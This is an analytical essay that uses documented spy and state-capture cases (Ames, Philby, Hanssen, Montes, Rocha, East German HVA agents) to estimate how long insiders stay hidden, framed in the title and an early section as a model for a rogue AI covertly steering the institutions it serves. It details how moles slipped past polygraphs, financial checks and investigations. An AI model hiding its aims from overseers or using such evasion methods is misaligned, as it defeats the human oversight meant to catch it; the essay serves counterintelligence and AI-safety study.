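# State capture, mafia infiltration and espionage as models for how long rogue AI manipulation of institutions could stay hidden

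## What covert subversion is and how to time it

Institutional subversion is the covert control or steering of an institution from inside, for purposes the institution would reject if it knew of them. Spies have done it to intelligence services, mafias to trade unions and town councils, drug cartels to security ministries, and business networks to whole governments. These cases differ widely, but in each one people inside the institution kept trusting someone they should not have trusted. Courts, archives and official inquiries have left enough dated evidence to attempt an estimate of how long that misplaced trust tends to last.

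Among humans, subversion takes three main forms: the mole, infiltration and state capture. A mole is a trusted member of an institution who secretly works for an outside service. The popular image is of an agent planted young who waits for years, but many moles offer themselves once they are already in post. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, coded 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 60% volunteered and 40% answered a recruiter, who in two cases out of five was a relative or friend and not a foreign service. (Her group is wider than moles proper, since it takes in leakers and people who broke export-control laws.)

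Moles can distort an agency's judgements as well as steal its secrets. Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union for decades, rose to head the anti-Soviet counterintelligence section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, points out that this put him where British and American officers formed their picture of the Soviet Union, so he did more than copy documents. Slanted assessments are probably harder to detect than theft. Stolen secrets tend to cause losses that somebody eventually counts, but a slanted assessment may cause no loss that anyone can count, because honest officers often get things wrong too.

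Infiltration means that an outside organisation places or recruits its own people inside an institution. Counterintelligence officers call much the same thing "penetration", which the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) explains as a foreign service having "infiltrated or recruited agents within U.S. organizations". By that definition, a service that runs a lone mole has carried out the smallest possible infiltration. Infiltration differs from running a lone mole when the organisation has several people inside and can replace the ones it loses, because arresting one of them then changes very little.

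In state capture, private actors shape a state's laws, appointments or agencies for their own gain. The term comes from research on the former communist economies of the 1990s. *Seize the state, seize the day*, a World Bank working paper by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), described firms that had shaped the rules to their own advantage, doing considerable harm to everyone else. The captors in those early accounts were businesspeople outside the government. Later scholars broadened the definition, and *State Capture* (2025), from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, also counts captors inside state institutions. The broader definition makes capture harder to time. When a captor already holds high office, there is no known date when the capture began, and if the office is high enough, it is unclear who is left to discover it.

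Covert subversion differs from ordinary corruption. *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) follows the original work in defining capture as improper influence over the making of laws and policy, and administrative corruption as improper influence over their implementation. A firm that bribes an inspector to ignore a breach leaves the rule in place, whereas a firm that has the rule written to suit it no longer needs the inspector. Hellman and colleagues found that capture and influence brought firms specific benefits, but administrative corruption did not.

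Covert subversion also differs from lobbying, which shapes rules too, often for private gain. The difference is concealment. Legislators who listen to a declared lobbyist know whose case they are hearing and can discount it. Legality does not separate the two. Daniel Kaufmann, writing for R4D, a development organisation, calls capture the "privatization of the rules of the game" and notes that it can be entirely legal, since captors legalise what would otherwise expose them to prosecution. The definition is harder to apply when a minister knows about the arrangement and approves of it, because nobody has deceived the minister. In that case, "the institution would reject it" has to refer to the institution's public mandate, not to the wishes of whoever currently runs it.

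People now also ask how long subversion by AI could stay hidden, because AI systems are taking up trusted positions inside agencies and firms. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said that within a couple of years the agency would build AI co-workers into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgements and check drafts against professional standards. Graves argues that a system with that much access, discretion and influence over how analysts see the evidence is in something like an insider's position, even though it has none of a human traitor's motives. The worrying case is a rogue AI, one that pursues ends its developers and users did not authorise and would stop if they saw them. There is no long record of such systems, but there is one of human insiders, although it has limits as a guide to software.

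### Four dates

Every case of subversion has, at least in principle, four dates.

The first act is the first thing the subverter does inside the institution for the hidden goal. It is distinct from his hiring and from the appearance of harm. The first warning is the earliest sign that something was wrong, whether or not anyone acted on it. The sign must have been recorded at the time because, after a scandal, colleagues reliably remember having had doubts. Discovery comes when someone able to act on the subversion learns of it. Removal is the end of the subverter's control, through arrest, dismissal, flight or the loss of the position.

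The hidden period runs from the first act to discovery, and the removal period runs from discovery to removal. From the first warning until discovery, the institution has a sign of the subversion in its files but does not understand it.

The question "how long did it go undetected?" has several correct answers. Press accounts usually count from the first act to the arrest, which includes the removal period in the hidden one. An inquiry looking for blame will count from the first warning, since nobody can fairly blame an institution for ignoring signs it did not yet have. Someone designing an alarm cares most about the gap between the first act and the first warning. Two writers can therefore give figures for the same spy that differ by years, and both be correct. All such figures come from cases that somebody discovered, so they leave out the best hidden ones.

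### Aldrich Ames, 1985 to 1994

Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who betrayed most of the agency's Soviet agents, is a good example because official investigators reconstructed his case almost day by day. The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which drew heavily on a CIA inspector general's report that involved interviews with more than 300 people. From 1983 Ames headed the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations. His job was to look for signs that a Soviet source had been found out or was a fake, and it gave him access to the agency's operations against Soviet intelligence officers worldwide.

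Ames's first act came on 16 April 1985, when he was in the middle of a divorce and worried about debts. He walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior officer there of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. His cover for the visit was that his superiors had approved meetings with a Soviet diplomat, Sergey Chuvakhin, to assess him as a possible source. The note inside the envelope asked for $50,000 and described two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA and whom the CIA already believed to be KGB plants. Ames regarded this information as nearly worthless, and he later described the plan as a one-time con. He collected the cash on 17 May. On 13 June, without any prompting from the KGB, he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources, part of five to seven pounds of paper that he had carried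 out of headquarters in plastic bags. By the definition above, the clock starts in April, not in June with the first serious harm.

The first warning is harder to date, but September 1985 is a fair choice, five months after the first act. In May the Soviet Union had suddenly recalled a CIA source, and some officers began to suspect a security problem, but Ames had not yet handed over his list. Suspicion fell instead on Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983 and who was also selling secrets to the KGB. In September the CIA learned that the KGB had arrested a source in Moscow. News of more arrests followed that autumn and winter, and the Soviet authorities later executed those agents. Howard had not known about any of them, and by the end of the year the division running Soviet operations understood that he could not be the whole explanation.

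Even that warning was less clear than it seemed in 1994. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found in its 2003 review that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who volunteered to the KGB in October 1985, had also betrayed many of the assets lost in those years. He and Ames had both named two FBI sources inside the KGB, Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin. Three traitors had therefore caused the losses that alarmed the CIA, but the Senate committee knew of only two, so its account was incomplete. A warning of this kind shows that something is wrong, but not who is responsible or how many people are involved.

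Over the next seven years, the CIA considered other explanations. It tested whether the KGB was reading its communications. A senior official reviewed the lost cases and concluded that each could be explained by its own problems. A four-person task force, which the agency set up in October 1986, spent months on a theory that a Marine guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy, which turned out to be false. The KGB added to the confusion by feeding the CIA stories that blamed the losses on bad tradecraft. Newer Soviet sources also seemed to be surviving, which made the problem less urgent. Meanwhile, Ames was working in Rome, where colleagues talked openly about his spending. One subordinate searched the office database and concluded that Ames was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but told no senior manager.

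Ames's spending eventually prompted a warning that named him. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house in August 1989. In November a colleague who knew that his wife's family was not rich told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames was living beyond his means and had known about the lost cases. By January 1990 the Treasury had supplied records of three large currency transactions. The only investigator on the case then left for a two-month training course, nobody covered for him, and when he returned his superiors gave him leads they thought more pressing. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá, relying on thin information, reported that Ames's in-laws were prominent and financially stable, and that autumn the inquiry went on hold. Investigators later found that Ames had spent at least $1,397,300 between 1985 and 1993, when his take-home pay totaled $336,164.

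Ames also passed two polygraph examinations, and the second damaged the investigation. In May 1986 his responses indicated deception when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his work made him sensitive to the subject, and the examiner accepted this. FBI specialists who read the charts in 1993 thought they also showed deception about disclosing secrets. In April 1991 he failed a question about concealed foreign contacts, but passed four days later with a different examiner. A background investigation full of remarks about his wealth reached the security office on the day of the first session, but the examiners did not have it and asked only routine questions about money. One of them noted that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". The investigators nonetheless became less suspicious of Ames after he passed. In this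 respect, a check that the subject can pass is worse than no check, because it gives investigators a reason to stop looking.

A joint CIA and FBI unit identified Ames largely through his bank records. The unit, formed in 1991, listed 198 employees with access to the lost cases and prioritized 29 of them. It obtained Ames's bank records in the summer of 1992, and in August one of its members noticed that he had made large cash deposits after meetings with Chuvakhin in 1985 and 1986, usually on the next business day. By October, when the unit traced most of the wire transfers to a Swiss account, it was relatively certain that Ames was the spy. October 1992 is the best date for discovery, because the unit could by then have asked for a full FBI investigation or for limits on his access.

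The FBI opened its intensive investigation of Ames only after the unit had issued its final report in March 1993. It wanted to catch him passing documents, and nobody made a conscious effort to restrict what he could see. A change in the CIA's computer system that autumn widened his access. In November he flew to Bogotá, met his handler twice and came back with cash. FBI agents arrested him on 21 February 1994, shortly before he was due to leave for a conference in Moscow.

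| From | To | Length | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act, April 1985 | First warning, September 1985 | 5 months | How soon the losses began to show |
| First act, April 1985 | Colleague's tip, November 1989 | 4 years 7 months | How soon a recorded suspicion reached Ames himself |
| First warning, September 1985 | Discovery, October 1992 | 7 years 1 month | How long the CIA misread the signs |
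| First act, April 1985 | Discovery, October 1992 | 7 years 6 months | Hidden period |
| Discovery, October 1992 | Arrest, February 1994 | 1 year 4 months | Removal period |
| First act, April 1985 | Arrest, February 1994 | 8 years 10 months | The "nine years" of most accounts |

Moving the discovery date to August 1992, when the deposits matched, or to March 1993, when the FBI took over, shifts the hidden period by only a few months either way. The choice between the first warning, the tip and the arrest makes a larger difference.

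How much of the seven and a half years was avoidable is debatable. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) found that the decisive records of meetings and deposits already existed in 1987 and 1988, but nobody asked for them until 1992. It also found that only about forty CIA employees had access to all the lost cases. Checking forty people's bank accounts is not a large job, which supports the inspector general's view that a joint investigation would have found Ames years earlier. But the review was written after Ames had been identified. In 1988 the CIA did investigate an employee who was spending far more than his salary, and after a year it learned that the money was a spouse's inheritance. Ames told almost the same story about his own wife, and investigators who had just seen such a story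 confirmed had some reason to believe him.

Catching Ames sooner would have protected the secrets he sold from Rome and from his later posts in Washington. It would have helped the agents he named on 13 June 1985 much less, because the KGB was arresting them within months, before the CIA had begun to look for a mole.

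## Moles in American, British and European services and how long they lasted

Ames stayed hidden for seven and a half years although he spent his money openly. Hanssen, Philby, Ana Montes and Victor Manuel Rocha were harder to detect, and by any count two of them lasted more than twice as long as Ames. Each was protected in a different way, and only partly by skill.

### Kim Philby, MI6

Soviet intelligence recruited Philby in London in June 1934, soon after he left Cambridge and six years before he worked for MI6. He used those years to hide his left-wing past, joining a society that promoted friendship with Nazi Germany and covering the Spanish Civil War for *The Times* from General Franco's side. When MI6 considered him in 1940, Valentine Vivian, one of its senior officers, vouched for him because he knew the family. MI5, the domestic security service, reported nothing against him. Yet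 that January a Soviet defector, Walter Krivitsky, had told MI5 that Moscow had sent a young English journalist to Spain during the war. MI5 therefore had a warning about Philby before he joined MI6, but nobody matched the description to him.

Once Kim Philby was inside MI6, his post protected him. He took over its anti-Soviet section in 1944. In September 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer under consular cover in Istanbul, offered the British a list of Soviet agents in London, including one who ran a section of British counter-espionage. The head of MI6 gave the case to Philby, who was probably the man Volkov meant. Philby alerted his Soviet handler, arranged to go to Istanbul himself and took his time getting there. By the time he arrived, Soviet officers had put Volkov on a plane to Moscow.

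From 1949 Philby was MI6's liaison officer in Washington, where he could see American secrets as well as British ones. He learned that investigators were close to identifying Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who also spied for Moscow, and helped warn him. Maclean fled in May 1951 with Guy Burgess, who had been lodging in Philby's house. The CIA would no longer work with Philby, and he resigned from MI6 that July.

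MI5's interrogators thought Philby was guilty but had no evidence that would stand up in court. Many of his old colleagues thought MI5 was persecuting an innocent man. In 1955 the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament he had no reason to conclude that Philby had betrayed the country. MI6 then used Philby as a source in Beirut, where he worked as a journalist. Firm evidence came only in 1962, when an old friend, Flora Solomon, reported that he had tried to recruit her in the 1930s. An MI6 officer confronted him in Beirut in January 1963. Philby partly confessed, then escaped to the Soviet Union.

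Philby therefore lost his access eleven years before anyone could prove he was a Soviet agent, whereas in the Ames case the proof came first. Trust based on class explains how Philby got into MI6 and why his colleagues defended him after 1951. It does not explain how he avoided exposure in 1945, because a Soviet agent of any class could have betrayed Volkov from that post.

### Robert Hanssen, FBI

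Hanssen had already spied for the Soviets before he approached the KGB in October 1985. He first sold secrets in 1979, to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, while he was an FBI agent in New York, and stopped after his wife caught him. He spied again from 1985 to 1991, broke off as the Soviet Union collapsed, and resumed in 1999. He stayed hidden for about 21 years but was spying for less than half of that time, and a dormant spy gives investigators very little to find.

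Hanssen never told the Russians his name, and he refused to meet his KGB handlers, leaving documents and collecting cash at hiding places in the parks of northern Virginia. So a defector could not have named him, and FBI teams that followed Soviet officers had no meeting to observe. Through his work in counterintelligence, he also knew what the FBI was watching. He could search its computer files for his own name and the places he used, and in the late 1980s he supervised a study of past Soviet penetration of the bureau.

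The Justice Department inspector general's 2003 review found that Hanssen went undetected more because of the FBI's weak internal security than because of his cleverness. In 25 years the bureau never gave him a polygraph test. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen had unexplained cash at home and might be spying, and the supervisor did nothing. In 1993 Hanssen broke into a colleague's computer and claimed he was demonstrating a security flaw. The same year he approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage. The Russians complained to the American government, but the FBI's inquiry did not identify him.

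After Ames's arrest, the FBI knew his spying did not explain all its losses. It assumed the remaining traitor worked at the CIA and spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley. It identified Hanssen in November 2000, when it bought material from a Russian source, and arrested him three months later.

### Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency

Montes worked for Cuba out of conviction and took no payment beyond some expenses. A fellow graduate student, Marta Rita Velázquez, introduced her to Cuban intelligence in 1984. Montes was already committed to Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, in September 1985, and she rose to be its senior analyst on Cuba. Velázquez escaped notice for longer than Montes, and Herbig lists her among the earlier spies whose cases came to light only after 2008.

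Montes carried almost nothing out of the building. She memorised documents during the day, typed them up at home and gave her handlers encrypted disks. She received instructions as coded numbers over shortwave radio. She did take the risk of meeting her handlers regularly for lunch in Washington restaurants. But she was not paid for spying, so her bank records, the kind of evidence that exposed Ames, would have shown only a civil servant's salary. According to Herbig, 68% of the Americans who began spying in 1990 or later also received no money for it, so a check for unexplained wealth would miss most of them.

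Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, passed a polygraph test in 1994. In April 1996 a colleague told Scott Carmichael, a counterintelligence investigator at the agency, that he was uneasy about her. Carmichael interviewed her that November, found her answers plausible and did not pursue the matter. In 2000 he learned that the FBI was looking for an unnamed Cuban agent in Washington, remembered the interview and realised that she fitted the details. The FBI watched her for most of a year and arrested her on 21 September 2001, partly because she was about to see American plans for the war in Afghanistan.

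Montes gave Cuba the identities of four undercover American intelligence officers. She also shaped what the American military read about Cuba, and contributed to a 1998 Pentagon assessment that Cuba posed little military threat. Critics have since said that Cuba planted that conclusion, but honest analysts also held it, and nobody has established how much her loyalty to Cuba changed the assessment.

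### Victor Manuel Rocha, State Department

In December 2023 the Justice Department charged Rocha, a retired ambassador, with having worked for Cuba since about 1981, the year he joined the State Department. He served on the staff of the National Security Council, where his duties included Cuba, and then as deputy head of the American mission in Havana. He was ambassador to Bolivia when he left the diplomatic service in 2002. From 2006 to 2012 he advised the head of Southern Command, the American military headquarters for the region that includes Cuba.

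An FBI undercover agent posing as a Cuban intelligence contact approached Rocha in November 2022. Over three meetings in Miami, Rocha described almost forty years of work for Cuba and said he had built a reputation as a man of the right. He also said he had last seen his handlers in Havana in 2016 or 2017, so contact was infrequent by then. He pleaded guilty in April 2024 and was sentenced to fifteen years in prison.

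His case is the longest of the four and the least documented. The forty-one-year figure depends heavily on what he told a man he thought was a comrade, and on his plea. Prosecutors charged him with acting as an agent of a foreign government and have not published a list of what he gave away. Herbig notes that this charge requires less evidence of the defendant's state of mind than the espionage statutes do, which may be why prosecutors have used it more often since 2001.

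After Rocha's arrest, Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA operative, said that a Cuban defector had named Rocha to him in 2006 and that the CIA had not believed it. If so, Rocha's rank and politics made a true accusation sound absurd. Rodríguez gave this account seventeen years later, so it does not count as a first warning unless a record from 2006 turns up.

| Mole | First act inside the institution | First recorded warning | Discovery | Loss of post or access | Hidden period |
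|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philby | 1940 | January 1940, before he joined | 1962, after strong suspicion in 1951 | 1951 | 22 years, or 11 to the suspicion |
| Hanssen | 1979 | About 1986, from the loss of FBI sources | November 2000 | February 2001 | 21 years |
| Montes | 1985 | April 1996 | Autumn 2000 | September 2001 | 15 years |
| Rocha | About 1981 | None on the public record | 2022 | 2002, then adviser until 2012 | About 41 years |

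### The 209 Americans

These four are a poor sample, because spies caught within weeks seldom become famous. Herbig's study is much less selective. She worked at PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre on personnel security. The Defense Department founded it after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold cipher material to the Soviet Union since the late 1960s. The centre's database covers convicted offenders and people who never went to court but against whom there was clear evidence, such as those who defected, killed themselves or received immunity. Coders worked mainly from press accounts, biographies and published case histories.

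Herbig grouped the 209 by when they began spying, not when they were arrested, and sorted them by how long they spied. "Intercepted" means the authorities stopped someone who had not yet passed anything.

| How long they spied | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
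| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

The share who failed or stopped within a year (the top two rows combined) was 29% in the earliest group, just over half among those who began in the 1980s, and 49% in the most recent group. Herbig attributes the jump in the 1980s to young enlisted servicemen who tried to make some money and usually failed. Across all three groups, 92 of the 209 failed or stopped within a year, and 56 (27%) spied for five years or more. The median is therefore between one and five years, probably nearer to one.

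Herbig calls the fall in long careers heartening, but part of it depends on counting spies who were intercepted before they passed anything. Without them, the share who lasted five years or more is 40% in the earliest group, 42% among those who began in the 1980s and 25% in the latest group. The fall between the first two groups disappears because it came from the many intercepted amateurs of the 1980s. The fall after 1990 remains, but it may be partly an artefact, since people who began recently have had less time to build a long career.

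The table's figures also tend to understate how long spies stayed hidden, because they measure the length of spying. The gap is largest for people who stop early or leave. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman, began writing to a jihadist website in London in late 2000 and gave it the route of an American battle group that was to sail the following spring. He had probably spied for a few months, but he stayed hidden for years. He left the Navy with an honourable discharge in 2002. Police later found the plan on a disk in a London house, and the FBI arrested him in March 2007.

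Rocha, who would belong with those who began in the 1980s, is missing from the data. He had not yet been publicly exposed when the study appeared in 2017.

### Convicted spies in Europe

The best recent European evidence comes from a 2026 study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, summarised in Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. The study covers 70 people convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024, and draws on open sources and interviews with prosecutors and journalists. Russia was behind about two-thirds of the cases, and a third of the spies worked with someone else, such as a partner or colleague. The researchers found that intelligence services now recruit people quickly for limited tasks as well as carrying out long infiltrations. Elina Elveborg Lindskog, who led the project, said that the sponsoring service does not care whether some of these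 recruits get caught.

An earlier FOI study by Michael Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson covered 62 people involved in known cases of infiltration and insider espionage from 2010 to 2021, of whom 42 had been convicted. FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) quotes Jonsson as calling them "the tip of an iceberg". Jonsson's later analysis of the convictions, *Espionage by Europeans* (2024), found that the typical offender was a middle-aged man who worked outside the defence and intelligence agencies. This matches the American trend, as 44% of the Americans who began spying in 1990 or later held no current security clearance.

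European cases vary in length as widely as the American ones. Ivan Dmitriev, an Estonian, supplied information to an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, from March to May 2025 (UNITED24 Media, *Estonian Citizen Exposed for Spying on Behalf of Russian Intelligence*, 2025). A court had convicted him by October. Estonia also convicted Viacheslav Morozov, a professor of political theory at the country's most prestigious university, who had spied for Moscow for 14 years (Fitzwilliam, *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies*, 2024). Because Morozov was an academic, his employer had no obvious secrets for him to steal, and no security office was responsible for checking him.

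Peyman Kia is the closest European parallel to Hanssen. He worked for the Swedish Armed Forces and then, in 2014 and 2015, for the Swedish Security Service, whose job includes catching spies. A court found that he had gathered some 90 classified documents and that he and his brother Payam had spied for the GRU from 2011 to 2021, according to International Business Times' *Swedish Intel Agent Gets Life For Spying For Russia*. The Security Service had been investigating since 2017, according to the Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Comment from the prosecutors on verdict concerning gross espionage*, and the brothers were arrested in September and November 2021. If the investigators had Kia's name from the start, the hidden period was about six years and the removal period about four. If they began with only a suspicion of a leak, the hidden period was longer.

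Conviction counts also depend on how hard each country looks for spies. By the count of Breached.company, a security vendor, Estonia accounts for 19 of FOI's 70 cases and Germany for eight, though Germany has more than sixty times as many people. The Estonian think tank ICDS credits the country's results to its laws, capable investigators and the will to prosecute. ICDS's *Russia’s Espionage in Estonia* (2019) lists 20 convictions since 2009, more than FOI counted over a longer period, so the two must have used different criteria. Elsewhere the law may keep cases out of the data. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar interviewed in Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, says many countries' laws date from a time when the police almost had to catch a spy red-handed.

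### Why most caught spies are brief and the notorious ones are not

Volunteer spies are in the most danger at the start of their careers, when they have to offer secrets to a stranger who may be an FBI agent. In all three of Herbig's periods, American volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press has widely reported that the FBI watches embassy entrances and tries to tap the phones. Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer for the Air Force, sold two thumb drives of data about the Air Force's satellite control network for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent he believed represented China.

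Philby and Montes never ran that risk, because a Soviet recruiter or a trusted friend came to them. Hanssen did volunteer, but anonymously, and he knew how the FBI watched the Soviets. Herbig's figures are consistent with this. Of the 209, 44% had finished within their first year. Of the 117 who got past it, 52% finished during the next four years, or roughly 17% a year. Some of these people will have stopped voluntarily, so the figures don't measure discovery alone, but the drop from 44% to 17% a year is large.

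That drop has two possible explanations. Spies may get safer with practice as they learn what the institution notices, or the clumsy ones may get caught early, so that those left after a few years were always hard to catch. Herbig's four bands are too broad to separate these explanations, and both are probably true to some extent. The second implies that repeating routine checks is unlikely to expose a mole who has lasted five years, because he has usually passed them already. Ames and Montes, for example, both passed polygraphs.

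The posts that make moles dangerous can also help them avoid detection. Philby, Ames and Hanssen all worked in counterintelligence, where they could see enemy agents' names, incoming accusations or the progress of investigations. Montes and Rocha lacked that access, but they were senior experts on Cuba, the country they secretly served, so colleagues who might have doubted their judgement were used to relying on it.

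Kevin Riehle, an intelligence scholar, warns against reading too much into the large number of low-level spies now being caught. In *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), he argues that the label "disposable" draws attention away from unidentified recruits who are moving on to more complex tasks. On that view, some of the short spying careers in Europe would have been long if the police had not ended them.

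The length of a spy's career is also less closely tied to the damage done than the famous cases suggest. A spy who lasts decades will usually have betrayed more, but Hanssen, like Ames, did some of his worst damage near the start. During his first short spell spying for the GRU, he exposed Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who had been one of America's best sources for nearly two decades. The FBI did not identify Hanssen for another twenty years.

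## East German agents in West Germany, counted after the archives opened

Philby, Hanssen and the Americans in Herbig's study are on record because somebody caught them. But after East Germany collapsed in 1989 and 1990, historians could count agents whom West German counterintelligence had never found. East German intelligence officers had destroyed most of their files, but a copy of their agent register ended up with the CIA. Archives elsewhere have exposed single spies, but hardly ever most of a network at once.

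### How the HVA recruited and ran West Germans

The Hauptverwaltung A (HVA) was the foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. It began in 1951 as a Soviet-directed service disguised as an economic research institute and joined the ministry two years later. Markus Wolf led it from the early 1950s until 1986. Müller-Enbergs (2021), in *Die HV A und ihre Militärspionage*, puts its final staff at 4,778 and its West German agents at about 1,550, of whom 449 worked inside institutions the HVA wanted to penetrate. Helmut Müller-Enbergs is a historian who worked for many years at the agency that kept the Stasi's files.

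The HVA mostly sought out agents instead of waiting for volunteers. According to its own records, 58% of its leads to possible recruits in West Germany came from existing agents and contacts, 11% from travel and visitor registrations and 6% from the Leipzig trade fair. It was most interested in secretaries, students and journalists. Students had no secrets, but they could later apply for jobs that gave them access to some. Recruits the HVA sought out did not have to risk approaching an embassy, as volunteers did.

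The HVA classified 54% to 68% of its West German agents as working out of political conviction, with the lower figure covering those who had no other motive. It classified 17% to 28% as motivated by money, 12% to 17% by attachment to the person who recruited them, and less than 1% by blackmail. HVA officers recorded these motives on forms and may have preferred flattering ones. Even so, many of the agents, like Montes, probably had no unexplained income.

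Some 13,400 East Germans also worked secretly for the HVA, nearly nine for every agent in the West. Many lent it an address or a telephone. Others travelled as couriers, or as instructors who briefed the agents. Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland, einig Spitzel-Land?* (2011), a report of a talk by Müller-Enbergs, describes how the instructors carried forged West German passports in the names of real people, whose papers East German border guards had copied. Agents in West German public offices then checked that the real person was not in prison or in trouble with the law.

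HVA officers worked two to an office, and neither knew what the other was working on. Two desks could run agents in the same West German ministry without either desk head knowing about the other. An officer who defected could therefore betray only part of the network. The HVA recovered from Gotthold Krauss's defection in 1953, which set off a wave of arrests, and from Werner Stiller's in 1979, which seriously damaged its scientific espionage. It also recovered from the defection of two officers who worked on the Christian Democrats, West Germany's main conservative party, though that set its work against the party back almost ten years.

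### What the HVA destroyed and what survived

The HVA began destroying selected files in November 1989. Lorries took most of the paper from its headquarters to a mill, in about a hundred loads by one account. Citizens occupied the Stasi's headquarters for a time on 15 January 1990. After that, small groups of officers gathered the remaining files into a few rooms and shredded them day and night, starting with the most sensitive. Bernd Fischer, an HVA department head, took charge of winding up the service, and the work ended in June 1990. The HVA's own officers, who had the most to hide, therefore chose which files to keep.

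About one in six of more than 63,000 case files still exists, according to a 2005 article by Müller-Enbergs for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation. Most of the surviving files are about the East German helpers, and few concern important agents. Almost all the annual plans and reports are gone, so historians can often establish that an agent delivered something but not why the HVA wanted it.

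Two finding aids fill part of the gap. SIRA was the HVA's electronic index of incoming intelligence. Officers entered each report's date, subject, grade and its source's registration number. The HVA left the index behind by mistake, and by the end of 1998 Stephan Konopatzky, of the Stasi files agency, had decoded it. The main political and military database lists 166,024 reports and is nearly complete from 1969 to 1987, but only 2,441 of perhaps 25,000 entries survive for 1988 and 1989. Only three-quarters of the entries in that database identify a source, and SIRA does not contain the reports themselves.

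Rosenholz ("rosewood") is the German code name for the microfilms the HVA made of its card indexes in January 1988 as a backup. The CIA obtained a copy, but nobody has established how, and the theory that the KGB passed it on is unproven. German officials consulted the cards in Washington in the 1990s, and the CIA later gave Germany CD-ROMs of the cards with German connections.

A researcher can trace a report to a person by using SIRA and the card files together. The SIRA entry gives a registration number. The case card with that number shows the type of case and the officer who ran it, and the person cards with the same number give real names. A separate statistical sheet lists the agent's age, job and motive but not the name.

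A case usually involved several people, and the cards seldom show which of them was the agent. Of 293,000 records, only about 6,000 relate to West German agents. The rest include East German helpers, people who merely interested the HVA, and perhaps 17,000 false identities, some of them taken from real West Germans without their knowledge. Surnames from "La" to "Li" are missing, as are at least 6,000 people whom the HVA registered after December 1987. In some cases the files agency knows that one of the people involved was an agent but cannot identify which one. The total is therefore more reliable than many of the individual identifications.

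### How many agents there were and how many West Germany had found

Müller-Enbergs estimates that about 12,000 West Germans and West Berliners worked for the Stasi over forty years, half of them for the HVA. In 1989 about 3,000 were active, about half of them for the HVA. He groups the agents the HVA had in 1988 by the decade in which it recruited them.

| Decade of recruitment | Still active in 1988 | Share |
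|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Nearly 80 | 5% |
| 1960s | About 220 | 14% |
| 1970s | About 450 | 29% |
| 1980s | Just over 800 | 52% |

A count taken on one date over-represents long careers, so the table does not show a typical length of service, but it does give a rough idea of how fast the HVA was losing agents. If the HVA had recruited equal numbers in each decade, the fall from 800 to 450 to 220 would mean that 6% or 7% of its established agents left each year for any reason. The rate for Herbig's identified spies, after their first year, was about 17%.

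At a loss of 6% or 7% a year, the HVA would have needed roughly 4,200 recruits to end up with 1,550. The estimate of 6,000 is higher, possibly because many recruits dropped out early and so don't appear in the table. The assumption of steady recruitment is also doubtful, because the HVA's full-time staff tripled between 1972 and 1989 and it may have recruited faster towards the end.

The share of agents that West German counterintelligence found is harder to estimate, because the number it exposed before 1989 is much less certain than the number it missed. About 4,450 of the 6,000 had stopped spying by the end of 1988, so it cannot have found more than 74%. The share would be that high only if none of them had stopped because they retired, died, changed jobs or lost interest. If discovery ended half of those careers, the service found 37% of all the agents; if it ended a quarter, 19%; and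 if a tenth, 7%.

The most reasonable estimate seems to be that discovery caused between about a tenth and a third of the departures, though this is based on judgement, not measurement. Defectors exposed agents in batches, and in the later 1970s a systematic search by the domestic intelligence service, the Verfassungsschutz, forced the HVA to pull out a considerable number of well-placed secretaries. But nearly one agent in six in 1988 was sixty or older, and spies of that age will often have stopped for ordinary reasons. If discovery caused a quarter of the departures, an established agent's chance of exposure was below 2% a year.

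About 1,550 agents were still working at the end, so West German counterintelligence had not stopped any of them. It may have turned a few into double agents, but one of the men in charge of double agents was himself working for the HVA.

Prosecutors then investigated all 1,553 people on the final list. By April 1998 they had dropped 1,134 of the cases (73%) for lack of suspicion or evidence, and courts had convicted 181 people. Of these, 118 received a fine or a suspended sentence and 62 received two years or more.

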